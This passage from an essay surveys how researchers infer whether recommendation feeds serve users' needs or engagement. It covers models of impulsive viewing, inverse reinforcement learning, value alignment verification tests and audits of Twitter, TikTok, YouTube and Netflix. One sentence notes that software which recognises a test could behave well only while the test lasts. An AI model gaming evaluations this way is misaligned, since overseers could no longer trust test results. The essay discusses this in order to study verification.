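YouTube Shorts now uses a more elaborate model of this kind. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) first estimates how much of a person's behaviour can be predicted from the length of the video, the person's usual habits and the session so far. It then explains the remainder with three hidden factors, for consumption, active response and valence (whether the reaction is positive or negative). Two people who watch a video to the end look the same on consumption even if one presses "like" and the other presses "dislike", and only valence separates them.

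Without further constraints, the model could mix these factors or reverse their signs and fit the data equally well, much as swapping p and q leaves session lengths unchanged. Chang and colleagues prevent this by specifying which factors can influence which behaviours, and by using satisfaction surveys and negative feedback to set which end of the valence scale is good. In three separately trained versions, videos that people liked and videos that drew negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on valence. In live tests, the model raised what the company calls a viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%.

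This should help with videos that people finish and dislike. It is less clearly useful for passive viewing, which Chang and colleagues name as part of the problem. People who watch one clip after another without reacting give little direct evidence about valence, and the ranking score still counts consumption.

### Who comes back

Opening an app may be a more deliberate decision than watching one more clip. In the two-selves model, the reflective self always decides whether to open the app, so the number of people who visit provides information about utility that session length doesn't.

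*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* illustrates this with users who have different alternatives. W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, span is 0.5, and value rises slightly with moreishness (v = 1 + 0.7p). With these settings, the model gives the following figures.

| Moreishness p | Average session of those who visit | Share who visit | Items per person, including those who stay away |
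|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 22% | 1.1 |

The share of users who visit shows that most people have decided they are better off elsewhere. An analyst who looked only at active users would miss this and might call it a success that sessions grew from two items to five. Total viewing gives a later warning than the share who visit, because it keeps growing until p is about 0.4, by which point about 8% of users have already left.

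The paper mentions a similar sign. If more people voluntarily switch on break reminders as the platform optimises for engagement, they are probably finding it harder to stop.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find it unrealistic that a user either visits or doesn't, and model how often each person returns. Every past session raises the rate of future visits for a while, through two separate effects:

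rate at time t = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over past sessions at times t′, and μ is the rate of visits that no earlier session triggers. Each session causes an expected α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through utility, and both numbers depend on what the user saw in that session. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the effects fade.

The key assumption is that impulse fades faster than utility, so β₁ is larger than β₂. In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is in days and the two α's are equal, impulse adds four times as much as utility to the rate of visits immediately after a session. A day later it adds a fifth as much, and after two days a hundredth. A visit on Thursday is therefore better evidence of whether Monday's session was worthwhile than a visit on Monday night.

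Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits and the content of each session are together enough to identify both effects, and that the standard estimation method converges on the right answer as data accumulate. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates, that the content varies enough to reveal all of a user's tastes, and that what the feed shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds will often violate the last condition because they learn from every visit.

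The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one, but it doesn't show that the slow one is utility, because habit is slow too. Some habits wouldn't affect the estimate of utility. For example, if a man opens the feed every night in bed whatever it showed him the night before, his visits count towards μ. But if gripping content builds the habit, the slow effect would depend on moreishness, and the method would report it as utility.

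Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. They cite evidence that utility correlates with long-term retention, and expect their method to give better guidance than engagement does, at least in aggregate. That expectation is reasonable for a feed that has never tried to maximise return visits. The correlation may weaken once a company tries to, because the company can bring people back through habit as well as usefulness. Even in the paper's own model, a company could raise the number of daily users by making sessions more moreish.

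They tested the method only on synthetic data generated by the model itself, so the results show that it works if the model's assumptions hold. It also needs a lot of data. To study the effect of the gap between β₁ and β₂, they used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. They suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help. When the two effects faded equally fast, the estimates of what the user valued were poor even with all 1,024,000 sessions.

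### Inferring satisfaction from clicks

The most ambitious proposals use no new signal. *MTRec* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats the user as the agent and applies inverse reinforcement learning to the record of what she clicked and skipped, to infer her "mental reward", or private satisfaction after each item. It assumes that users act to maximise their total mental reward and that disappointment changes what they do next. If a reader clicks on a news story because of its headline and finds the story unpleasant, she will avoid similar ones, and the method can use that avoidance to give the original click a low reward.

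The researchers added this reward to the training of existing recommendation systems:

- On Amazon data, it usually improved predictions of users' responses, though often only slightly. One model's score for books rose from 0.865 to 0.873, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- In a simulated online shop, it raised the click rates of two systems from 54% to 68% and from 71% to 91%.
- In a seven-day live test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, it raised average viewing time by about 7%.

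Zhao and colleagues take the increase in viewing time as evidence of better recommendations. It may be, but the paper's premise is that clicks don't always reflect satisfaction, and viewing time has the same weakness.

They acknowledge that testing the mental reward directly is almost impossible, because nobody has recorded the true values. Their evidence is indirect. Average reward falls over the first ten steps of a user's history, which they attribute to fatigue, and some of the actions people took receive low rewards, which they interpret as clicks that didn't reflect preferences. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither involves comparing the reward with anything a user reported. The Amazon data come from customer reviews, so comparing the reward with customers' star ratings would be a more direct test.

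Potential shaping makes such a check more important, because very different rewards for individual clicks can fit the same choices. MTRec selects one of the many rewards that fit, partly by penalising large rewards. A low reward for a particular click could therefore reflect disappointment, or it could result only from how MTRec made that selection.

The method also depends on regret changing behaviour. It could work well for misleading headlines, which people learn to avoid. It would work badly for a user who regrets watching the serial every morning but watches it again every night, because if we assume she maximises her satisfaction, we must conclude that the serial gives her some.

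### When the feed changes the people who judge it

All these methods assume that the feed can measure a user's judgement without changing it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* acknowledges that it models users as static, and cites research suggesting that habit formation may play a major role in overconsumption. Agarwal and colleagues also note that what people find useful can change, and suggest collecting data often enough that it barely changes between rounds. This keeps the estimates current, but it doesn't require keeping a record of what a user wanted before the feed changed her tastes.

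Suppose that in January a woman would rate an evening of cooking lessons 8 and an evening of serials 4, and her feed shows her serials. By June she has lost interest in cooking and would rate the lessons 3 and the serials 7. Her score on a satisfaction survey rises from 4 to 7. The feed is making the right choice by her June tastes, but it has been giving her the worse evening for six months by her January tastes.

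Her answers can be honest and accurate in both months, so a better questionnaire wouldn't settle which month's answers to use. Favouring the earlier tastes isn't always right either, since people also acquire tastes they are glad to have, often because someone kept recommending things they didn't like at first. Defining need as what a user would want on reflection doesn't specify when the user should reflect.

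A feed can also change the average survey rating by changing which users remain to respond. If five users rate their sessions 2 and five rate them 4, the average is 3. If the five who gave the lower rating leave, the average rises to 4, even though nobody is better off. Meta weights its survey responses to correct for sampling and non-response, but users who have left the app are no longer in the population it samples.

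Using survey answers in ranking also makes them harder to interpret. Meta's feed now promotes videos that its model predicts users will rate highly, so ratings may rise because the videos are better or because the feed has been optimised for whatever makes people tick a high number at that moment. An observer would do better with a question that plays no part in the ranking, such as one asked the next morning by somebody else. That would address the incentive to chase ratings, but it wouldn't resolve the case of the woman in June, because the feed has also helped to shape her answer to whether she is glad that her tastes have changed.

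## What does an experiment show that a log cannot?

Contents A and B produce identical session lengths, but a platform could tell them apart by interrupting users. Suppose it suggests a break after the third item, and the interruption always lets the user's reflective self decide whether to continue. Users will then continue only if they still want more, and those who had been continuing only on impulse will leave.

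| Share of users who go from a third item to a fourth | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Without a break | 83% | 83% |
| With a break | 66% | 16% |

These figures follow from the model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. If A and B were the only possibilities, eight or nine interrupted sessions would typically give odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the right one. The break would also identify a user with no impulsive self whose sessions looked the same, because that user would carry on after it 83% of the time.

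Two hypotheses that make the same predictions for every situation in the log may make different predictions for one outside it, and an experimenter can create that situation. The break works because it briefly switches off moreishness without changing span.

An experiment can't settle whether a proxy is misaligned if it measures the wrong outcome. For example, Luo and colleagues' randomised trial of the bedtime campaign mainly measured use, so it couldn't show whether the extra viewing was good for people.

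### Breaks and autoplay

A platform could also scatter breaks through the feed. The paper treats a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span, since being told to rest doesn't satisfy anyone's interest in the content. It proves that a random mixture of items behaves like a single kind of content whose parameters are the averages of the items' parameters. If one item in ten is a break that has no moreishness or value and never ends the user's interest, the model predicts the following.

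| | Average session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A without breaks | 6 items | 11.5 |
| A with breaks | 6.4 items | 11.1 |
| B without breaks | 6 items | 1 |
| B with breaks | 4.8 items | 2.2 |

Breaks slightly annoy A's users but hardly change how long they stay. With breaks, B's users leave sooner and are better off. So if sessions become much shorter after a platform introduces breaks, that is evidence that its content is moreish.

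Autoplay should have the opposite effect, because it makes the reflective self less likely to regain control. In the paper's example, a platform switches autoplay on and finds that viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos. The platform could reasonably conclude that the gossip is more moreish. A type of content that gets much of its traffic from videos embedded in other apps is probably moreish too, because those viewers never decided to visit the platform.

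According to the paper, these conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what each change does to users and "cannot be inferred from data alone". A break might annoy someone who was enjoying the feed, and a user absorbed in a serial might dismiss the break by reflex. It would help to check whether the people who left came back within a few minutes, since users who were interested but irritated might do so.

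### Users who misread their own experience

A break tests whether people are choosing on impulse, but people can also deliberately keep choosing something because they are wrong about how well it serves them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks when an observer could detect this mistake.

The paper models the user's choices as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. For example, a man picks one of four cooking channels each evening, and the recipe either works or fails. Option k succeeds with probability μₖ. After each attempt, he updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. He then chooses the next option by Thompson sampling, which means he draws a plausible success rate for each option at random from his current beliefs and picks the option with the highest. He therefore explores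 when he is unsure and settles on one option as he learns.

A biased user reasons in the same way but from distorted evidence. The paper considers two kinds of distortion:

- With a *static* bias, the user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever he believed beforehand.
- With *confirmation bias*, he is more likely to register a failure as a success the more confident he already was in that option.

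The observer sees which option the user picks each time, but neither the real outcome nor the outcome the user thinks he got.

Theorem 4.3 concerns static bias. It states that a biased user facing success rates μₖ chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the success rates were

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ).

One of the paper's examples has u = 0.75 and v = 0.15.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
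|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate for the biased user | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Real success rate for an unbiased user who behaves identically | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The proof goes one choice at a time. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. If they pick option k, each registers a success with the same probability, νₖ. Their beliefs therefore change in the same way, which gives them the same probabilities for the second choice, and so on. The observer's odds that the user is biased therefore don't change, however many choices the observer sees.

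The bias can make the worse option seem better. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, an option that works 80% of the time seems to work 40% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. This user will come to favour the worse option, and his record of choices will look the same as that of someone for whom that option really is better.

Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating 10,000 users of each type and training standard classifiers on up to 800 choices per user. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.500 ± 0.003, no better than guessing.

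The theorem applies to a record of choices alone, and real logs often hold more. In the same simulations, an observer who could also see the real outcomes learned which users were biased. A coding assistant's log may show whether the program ran, and a shop's log may show whether the customer returned the shoes. Such data help if they show how well the choice served the user. Watch time doesn't show this, because a video can play to the end even if it was no use to the viewer.

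Data on many users in the same environment could also help, since their combined behaviour might reveal the real success rates. But if those rates can vary from user to user without restriction, a population of biased users can still look like an unbiased one.

### Forcing failures

The paper's Theorem 5.2 shows how an experimenter could expose confirmation bias. The experimenter picks an option that the user already trusts and makes it fail many times in a row. The user's next choice shows which type he is, because an unbiased user stops choosing the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias registers the failures as successes, becomes more confident in it, and keeps choosing it.

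In the main simulation, the user starts out trusting the option as if he had seen it succeed five times and fail once, an expected success rate of 5/6, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user estimates the rate at 5/22, or 23%, which is below his estimates for the two alternatives (33% and 38%). A biased user who registered every failure as a success would estimate it at 21/22, or 95%.

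The simulations compared two versions. In one, the experimenter also dictates the user's choices during the test. In the other, the user chooses freely, and the option fails whenever he picks it.

| | Experimenter dictates choices | User chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until the observer is right 95% of the time | 16 | 27 |
| Failures an unbiased user suffers, on average | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The theorem guarantees this accuracy only after 260 rounds in the first version, so its bound is very conservative. Free choice takes longer but causes fewer failures, because an unbiased user soon stops picking the option.

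However, the bias in this simulation is extreme. When the biased user is 83% confident in an option, he recognises a failure fewer than three times in 10,000. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that the user initially recognised about 8% of failures, the test still worked, taking 18 rounds when his choices were dictated and 34 when they were free. At about 11%, the free-choice version did not reach the target within 600 rounds. They haven't tested people. When Qwen3-4B, a small language model, played the user, it reported at most 35% of failures as successes, so it recognised most of them. A person with a bias that mild would be much harder to detect than the original simulated user.

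The two theorems also concern different biases. The paper proves that static bias cannot be detected from a record of choices, and that forced failures expose confirmation bias if the user is confident enough at the start. It leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching, so it doesn't establish that any bias can be revealed only by experiment. The broader case for experiments doesn't depend on this result.

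Forced failures can be useless for detecting static bias. If v is zero, a biased user sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for one. Biased and unbiased users then register every forced failure correctly, so the test cannot distinguish them. Forced successes should work better here. If u is 0.75, an option that always succeeded would seem to succeed three times in four to the biased user and every time to an unbiased one. To choose the right test, the experimenter has to know roughly what kind of bias to look for.

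### Setting the feed a test

The same approach works on the feed. Three choices between a clip that meets the user's need much better and one that is much more engaging can be enough to tell whether the feed follows need or engagement. An experimenter with access to the ranking software could add such pairs to its list of candidates, for example by including a bedtime reminder at 1 a.m., when the catalogue would normally have none.

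An experiment can also use pairs of clips that have equal predicted watch time but differ in how well they serve the user. A feed that ranks by expected minutes should choose between them at random, while a need-serving feed should favour the better one. If the clips differ by two standard deviations in need, and the noise level is the one used earlier, about 14 such choices would give odds of 100 to 1. That is more than three, but a company might agree to this version more readily because it doesn't reduce viewing time.

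*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) looks for the shortest test that could certify an agent's objective in general, which it compares to a driving test. It finds that two questions can be enough, where each question is a specially built environment and the answer is everything the agent would do in it.

The tester starts with a target reward function, which gives the right score for every situation, and rescales it so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. In each test environment, an agent in any other situation can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best situation with probability α and the worst with probability 1 − α. An agent with the target reward should be indifferent when α equals the situation's score. In one environment, the tester sets α slightly below that score everywhere, so the agent should always stay.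 In the other, α is slightly above it, so the agent should always gamble. An agent that does both must score every situation almost exactly as the target does.

The need scores of the four clips in the earlier example can serve as a target.

| Clip | Need score | Rescaled | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Reminder to sleep | 6 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Comedy sketch | 4 | 0.43 | 5 |
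| Next episode of a serial | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose the tester offers the feed a choice between the reminder and a slot that plays the cooking lesson with probability α and otherwise the episode. With a tolerance of 0.05, a need-serving feed should pick the reminder when α is 0.66 and the gamble when α is 0.76. A feed that maximises minutes fails this test because it picks the gamble both times. Even at 0.66, the gamble yields about 18 minutes on average, while the reminder yields only one.

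If an agent passes for every situation, the guarantee also covers untried environments with the same situations and target reward. With a tolerance of 0.05 and γ at 0.9, the agent's total reward will be at most 1 below the best achievable, on a scale where no total can exceed 10. Checking an objective is also easier than discovering it. This check always needs two tests, whereas Amin and Singh's method for learning an unknown reward by choosing environments needs more as the number of situations grows.

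The guarantee depends on three strong assumptions. One is that the agent is rational, meaning that it always chooses what maximises some fixed reward. Without this, good answers in the test are weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere, and software that recognised the test could behave well only while it lasted. Brown and colleagues also prove that no finite number of observed actions can certify an arbitrary agent with certainty, because one that acts at random may give all the right answers. If each question had two options and one right answer, such an agent would pass ten questions about once in a thousand attempts. High confidence is still possible, but it takes far more than two questions.

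The tester must also be able to build any environment. The company could do this in a simulator, and a regulator could if the company handed over its software. An outsider can't set up a gamble with odds of their choosing in a live feed, let alone do so for every situation a user might be in.

Finally, the tester must already know the target reward. For a feed, this means a need score for every situation, which the engagement log does not contain. If a poor survey gave the reminder a score of 3 instead of 6, its rescaled score would be 0.29, and a feed that did serve need would fail the test for choosing the reminder over a gamble worth 0.34. Brown and colleagues built tests from people's preferences in a driving simulator. With a simulated person whose preferences followed a fixed formula, their best tests classified every agent correctly, and one needed six questions. With real people's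 preferences, a pilot test was right 72% of the time.

Even if we knew exactly what users need, we couldn't distinguish a feed that optimises watch time from one that is designed to meet users' needs but mistakenly estimates them from minutes watched, because both would fail in the same way. To tell them apart, an experiment would still have to introduce new evidence about those needs, as well as different clips.

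### Learning the objective from several environments

An observer who can't build environments may still find a feed operating in more than one. The feed that shows a reminder at 1 a.m. might be optimizing for the user's sleep or for the 40 extra minutes a rested user will watch tomorrow. Suppose the feed's data show that the user is about to spend several weeks without internet access. A feed that counts only minutes will show the episode instead, because the user won't be watching tomorrow, while a feed that gives enough weight to sleep will still show the reminder.

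*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* turns this idea into a theorem. One environment leaves the total value v(s) of every situation free. With two environments and the same reward in both, the two versions of the formula must agree for every situation and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(next)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(next)]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the possible next situations in each environment. With 1,000 situations and 20 clips, there are 20,000 equations for 2,000 unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward except for a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour. In some cases, two agents in the same environment are enough if they discount the future at different rates.

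"Differ enough" was hard to check in the original version. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a calculation. The observer arranges the coefficients of the unknown values in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent constraints. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, or 1,999 in this example. The same method extends to three or more agents. If only the discount rate varies, identification requires different actions to lead to sufficiently different situations.

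Rolland and colleagues also found that if part of the situation changes by itself, whatever the agent does and whatever else happens, the full reward can't be identified from any number of environments. Feeds meet this condition because nothing they show affects the time of day. A feed might receive a bonus at 1 a.m. regardless of which clip it shows, and no observer could detect this. The bonus wouldn't affect the feed's choices, so this particular gap is harmless. More generally, they show that an observer can sometimes predict what an agent would do in a new environment without identifying its reward.

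A reward is easier to identify when it is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as engagement and need. But the features must be linearly independent, so an observer who measures need by minutes watched gains nothing from a second environment. The method also finds weights only for the features the observer has listed.

All these results assume that the observer knows how each environment responds to each action, how strongly the agents discount the future, and how noisy their choices are. Two environments that differ only slightly may pass the rank test, but small errors in the data then cause large errors in the inferred reward. None of these results overcomes Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since the observer has assumed the planner from the start.

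The hardest condition for an outsider to verify may be that the reward stays the same. An outsider could compare a feed in two countries, or before and after a law that requires breaks. But companies retrain their ranking software and adjust its weights, and a new law gives them a particular reason to do so. If the feed behaves differently, the outsider has to establish that the company didn't also change the objective.

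### What experiments cost users

Biechy and colleagues think even 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for a real product. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and limit tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can verify the evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Consent also makes staged failures less informative, because someone who knows the failures are staged has no reason to lose faith in the option, whether or not that person is biased. Showing people genuine evidence against their beliefs avoids both the deception and this problem.

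An experiment can also misclassify users. If one user in twenty is biased, and a test is right 95% of the time for biased and unbiased users alike, half of the people it flags will be unbiased. Some of those who persist with an option may know something the experimenter doesn't. As the paper notes, detecting a bias doesn't correct it or make the user better off.

Not testing can also harm users. In the simulations, users with confirmation bias had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds by choosing inferior options, and many had settled permanently on one. These simulated users, again, hardly ever notice a failure, so the figure is a poor guide to real people's losses.

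Breaks are much easier to justify. A platform can tell people about them in advance, they take a few seconds, and in the model they help the users whose sessions they shorten. Switching off autoplay for a random group is similarly mild. It is more troubling to make a live feed select between a clip that better meets the user's need and one that is more engaging, if the experimenter expects it to select the worse clip. A real person then has to watch that clip or skip it.

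Experimenters can avoid this by testing the system without its users. A company can run a copy of its ranking software on invented candidate lists, outside auditors can use test accounts, and researchers can vary what they tell an AI assistant about its grader. Experimenters will still need real people to find out which clip serves users better, but they can survey people without giving anyone a worse feed.

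## What have audits of real feeds established?

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the feed of Twitter, now X, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then saw their roughly 20 tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

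The study uses their answer to that last question (yes, indifferent or no) as its measure of need. The measure is crude, but it doesn't come from engagement. Twitter's algorithm, by contrast, worked by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones.

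| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm picked were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and readers thought worse of the other side after reading them.

Overall, Twitter's ranking gave people very slightly more of what they said they wanted than a chronological list did. It gave them less of what they wanted when the tweets were political, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. This is good evidence of a gap between what the feed shows and what people want for political tweets, but it doesn't identify the feed's objective. A ranking meant to show people what they want could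 produce the same results if it treated angry replies as a sign of interest.

A chronological list is also a weak baseline, so Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of 20 or so. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one. Twitter didn't have the survey answers needed to build this timeline, so the timeline is an upper limit on how well any ranking of those tweets could have done by this measure.

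The third timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. In the Facebook audit described earlier, asking people seemed to correct a bias in their clicks, but Milli and colleagues think people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, an observer can't assume that users don't want the things in their feed that look unhealthy.

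The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. The algorithm also influenced the chronological list, since people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

A later, longer experiment compared three feeds over two months, with weekly surveys (Northwestern University, 2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. The third feed cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers knew the engagement feed's objective because they had designed it themselves to resemble the feeds of the major platforms. The result is therefore evidence about how such a ranking affects people, but it doesn't establish what objective any particular company is pursuing.

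### Feeds that follow users' instructions

Researchers can also let people describe the feed they want and see how far the existing one falls short. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) did this on YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. Its browser extension lets people ask for changes such as more scientific facts or less video game content. In the full version, it prompts them to refine these requests while they scroll. It then steers YouTube's algorithm by simulating the viewing behaviour of someone with those preferences, and adds and removes some videos itself. A comparison group used a version that did nothing until they took the initiative.

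Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% of the comparison group's feed. The comparison group's feed clearly had room for improvement, although the other four fifths of its videos weren't necessarily unwelcome.

In the comparison group, watch time would have been a poor guide to which videos people wanted. Wanted videos made up 20.3% of that group's feed and 21.0% of its watch time, so on average people watched a wanted video only about 4% longer than any other. The same calculation gives 46% for the group with the full version. Each group had only seven or eight people, so both figures are very rough, but the first suggests that watch time can reveal little about which videos people wanted.

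The experiment is evidence that the feed doesn't match what users need. It is weak evidence about YouTube's objective, because a feed designed to serve users' needs would also respond to simulated viewing if it learned from behaviour.

When hardly anyone uses a feed's controls, that is weak evidence that people are happy with the default, though platforms might reply that anyone who dislikes their feed can adjust it. In Barua and colleagues' study, people in the comparison group could adjust their feeds but made an average of only 0.14 refinements each in ten days, against 11.5 for people who received prompts. Some forgot the extension was there. Another small study, *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), found that effort is an obstacle even for willing users. In it, 15 users of the social network Bluesky built feeds by describing them to a language model, which turned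 the descriptions into sources, filters and a ranking. Over several weeks, participants found new content and got rid of irrelevant or toxic posts, but curating a feed took more work than they were used to, and some struggled with it.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) report a similar result for news in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts in a mock feed. They measured quality by the reliability rating that the company NewsGuard gives a source. When asked to put together a feed for an invented person, the participants made one that was higher in quality than an engagement-maximising feed and that they found more satisfying.

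The researchers deliberately left out four people who showed no gap, so the interviews can't establish how common the gap is. Participants blamed it on algorithms that put engagement first. They may be right, but the study didn't test this explanation on any platform.

### Inferring what drives a feed

None of these studies investigates how a company's algorithm selects content. Researchers who do usually use viewing histories that users have donated, or automated accounts that the researchers run.

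European data protection law lets people request their data from platforms, and 347 TikTok users donated theirs to a research project. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos watched by each of the 220 donors who had watched that many. They counted a video as personalised if it was connected to something the user had done before, such as by sharing a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos the user had liked. After allowing for chance matches, they estimated that TikTok was following users' known interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

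They then compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds to the quarter with the least.

| | Least personalised | Most personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Share from accounts the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of each video watched | 84% | 93% |

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation on TikTok and that watching matters less. This comparison is partly circular, because the method counts a video as personalised when it shares a hashtag with one the user liked earlier. The more videos someone likes, the more chances later videos have to match, whatever TikTok's algorithm did. People will also like more videos in a feed that suits them, so personalisation may lead to likes rather than the other way round.

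Even a perfect list of the drivers a feed learns from would not show what it uses that learning for, which is its objective. A feed designed to serve users' needs would also learn from likes, so finding that likes are a driver does not establish which objective the feed has.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) combined donated histories of 2.65 million videos with a study of 68 people who used TikTok for ten minutes at a time. The researchers found that recommendations did not reflect the actions people had just taken, though many users think the feed reacts at once. In a small experiment, they also hid a few recommended videos at random without participants' knowledge, and participants rated the experience noticeably worse. Whatever TikTok's algorithm is optimising for, its sequence of videos seems to have some value to viewers, at least by their ratings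 at the time.

Donated data come from real people with needs, and they cover months or years. They lack the candidate videos that the feed didn't show, the scores it gave them, and any record of whether the person was glad afterwards. Researchers control everything a software-run account does, so they can establish cause and effect. But these accounts have no needs, so they can't be used to show that a feed fails to meet people's needs.

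### Does "Not interested" work?

The most thorough recent test with software-run accounts, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), examined TikTok's "Not interested" button. Accounts first showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and then watching every video about it that came up. Within 200 videos, the chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for the cooking and betting accounts and 38% for the fitness accounts. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

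The researchers then copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts so they could treat accounts with identical histories differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a feed with no personalisation.

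That last result is evidence about the feed's objective, because the study's accounts watched each video on the topic before using the button to reject it. The two signals conflicted, and the feed responded to the rejection. This counts against the simplest accusation, that TikTok just shows more of whatever holds people's attention. The feed could still be maximising use over months, since a company that wants people to come back has good reason to act on their complaints.

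In ten of the 15 longer runs, five per topic, the button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
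|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The relapses don't prove that the feed puts watching above people's stated wishes. Suppose a man rejects betting videos in March and watches several in April. He may have changed his mind, or he may have given in to something he is trying to quit. A feed that served his needs would bring the videos back in the first case and hold them back in the second, but his behaviour is the same in both. Neither reason applied to the test accounts, so the study can't show whether TikTok's response was the right one.

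Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who report that the button does nothing for them. People have many interests and are less persistent than software, and a statistically significant change can still be smaller than users hoped for. Users may also not find the button, which is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press. This placement is weak evidence that TikTok doesn't prioritise learning what people don't want, since a company eager to learn this would presumably make the button more obvious.

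### What only the company can measure

Outsiders usually can't see how likely the feed was to show something else, and a company can record exactly that. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe how Netflix does it. Part of its system deliberately chooses with some randomness and logs the probability π of each choice. Analysts can then estimate how people would have responded under a different rule by weighting each response r by 1/π:

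estimate = Σ(r/π) ÷ Σ(1/π)

The sums run over the occasions when the logged choice matches what the other rule would have chosen.

Suppose that half of 1,000 viewers love documentaries and half prefer drama, and that Netflix shows a row of documentaries to the first group with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second watch when they see the row, the raw log has 275 viewings from 500 appearances, or 55%. Weighting each viewing by the inverse of the probability that the row was shown gives an estimate of 35%, the rate Netflix would get by showing the row to everyone. An outsider who had the log but not the probabilities couldn't make this correction without modelling how the system determines who sees the row.

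Netflix uses the method to estimate what it would lose if it removed a title or a row and the system replaced it with the next-best option. It compared these estimates with the results of 11 experiments in which it had removed rows. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects, so in this case Netflix can learn from its logs much of what it would otherwise need an experiment to learn.

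Those experiments measured engagement, so Netflix can say with some confidence how much viewing a row adds, but the framework doesn't measure whether people were better off for it. The formula could be used with a different measure, because r can be any outcome that the company records. If r were a survey answer from the next morning, the same calculation would estimate how much a row contributes to satisfaction.

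Experiments on a live feed need the same kind of cooperation, which Luo and colleagues had for their study of the bedtime campaign.

### What X has published

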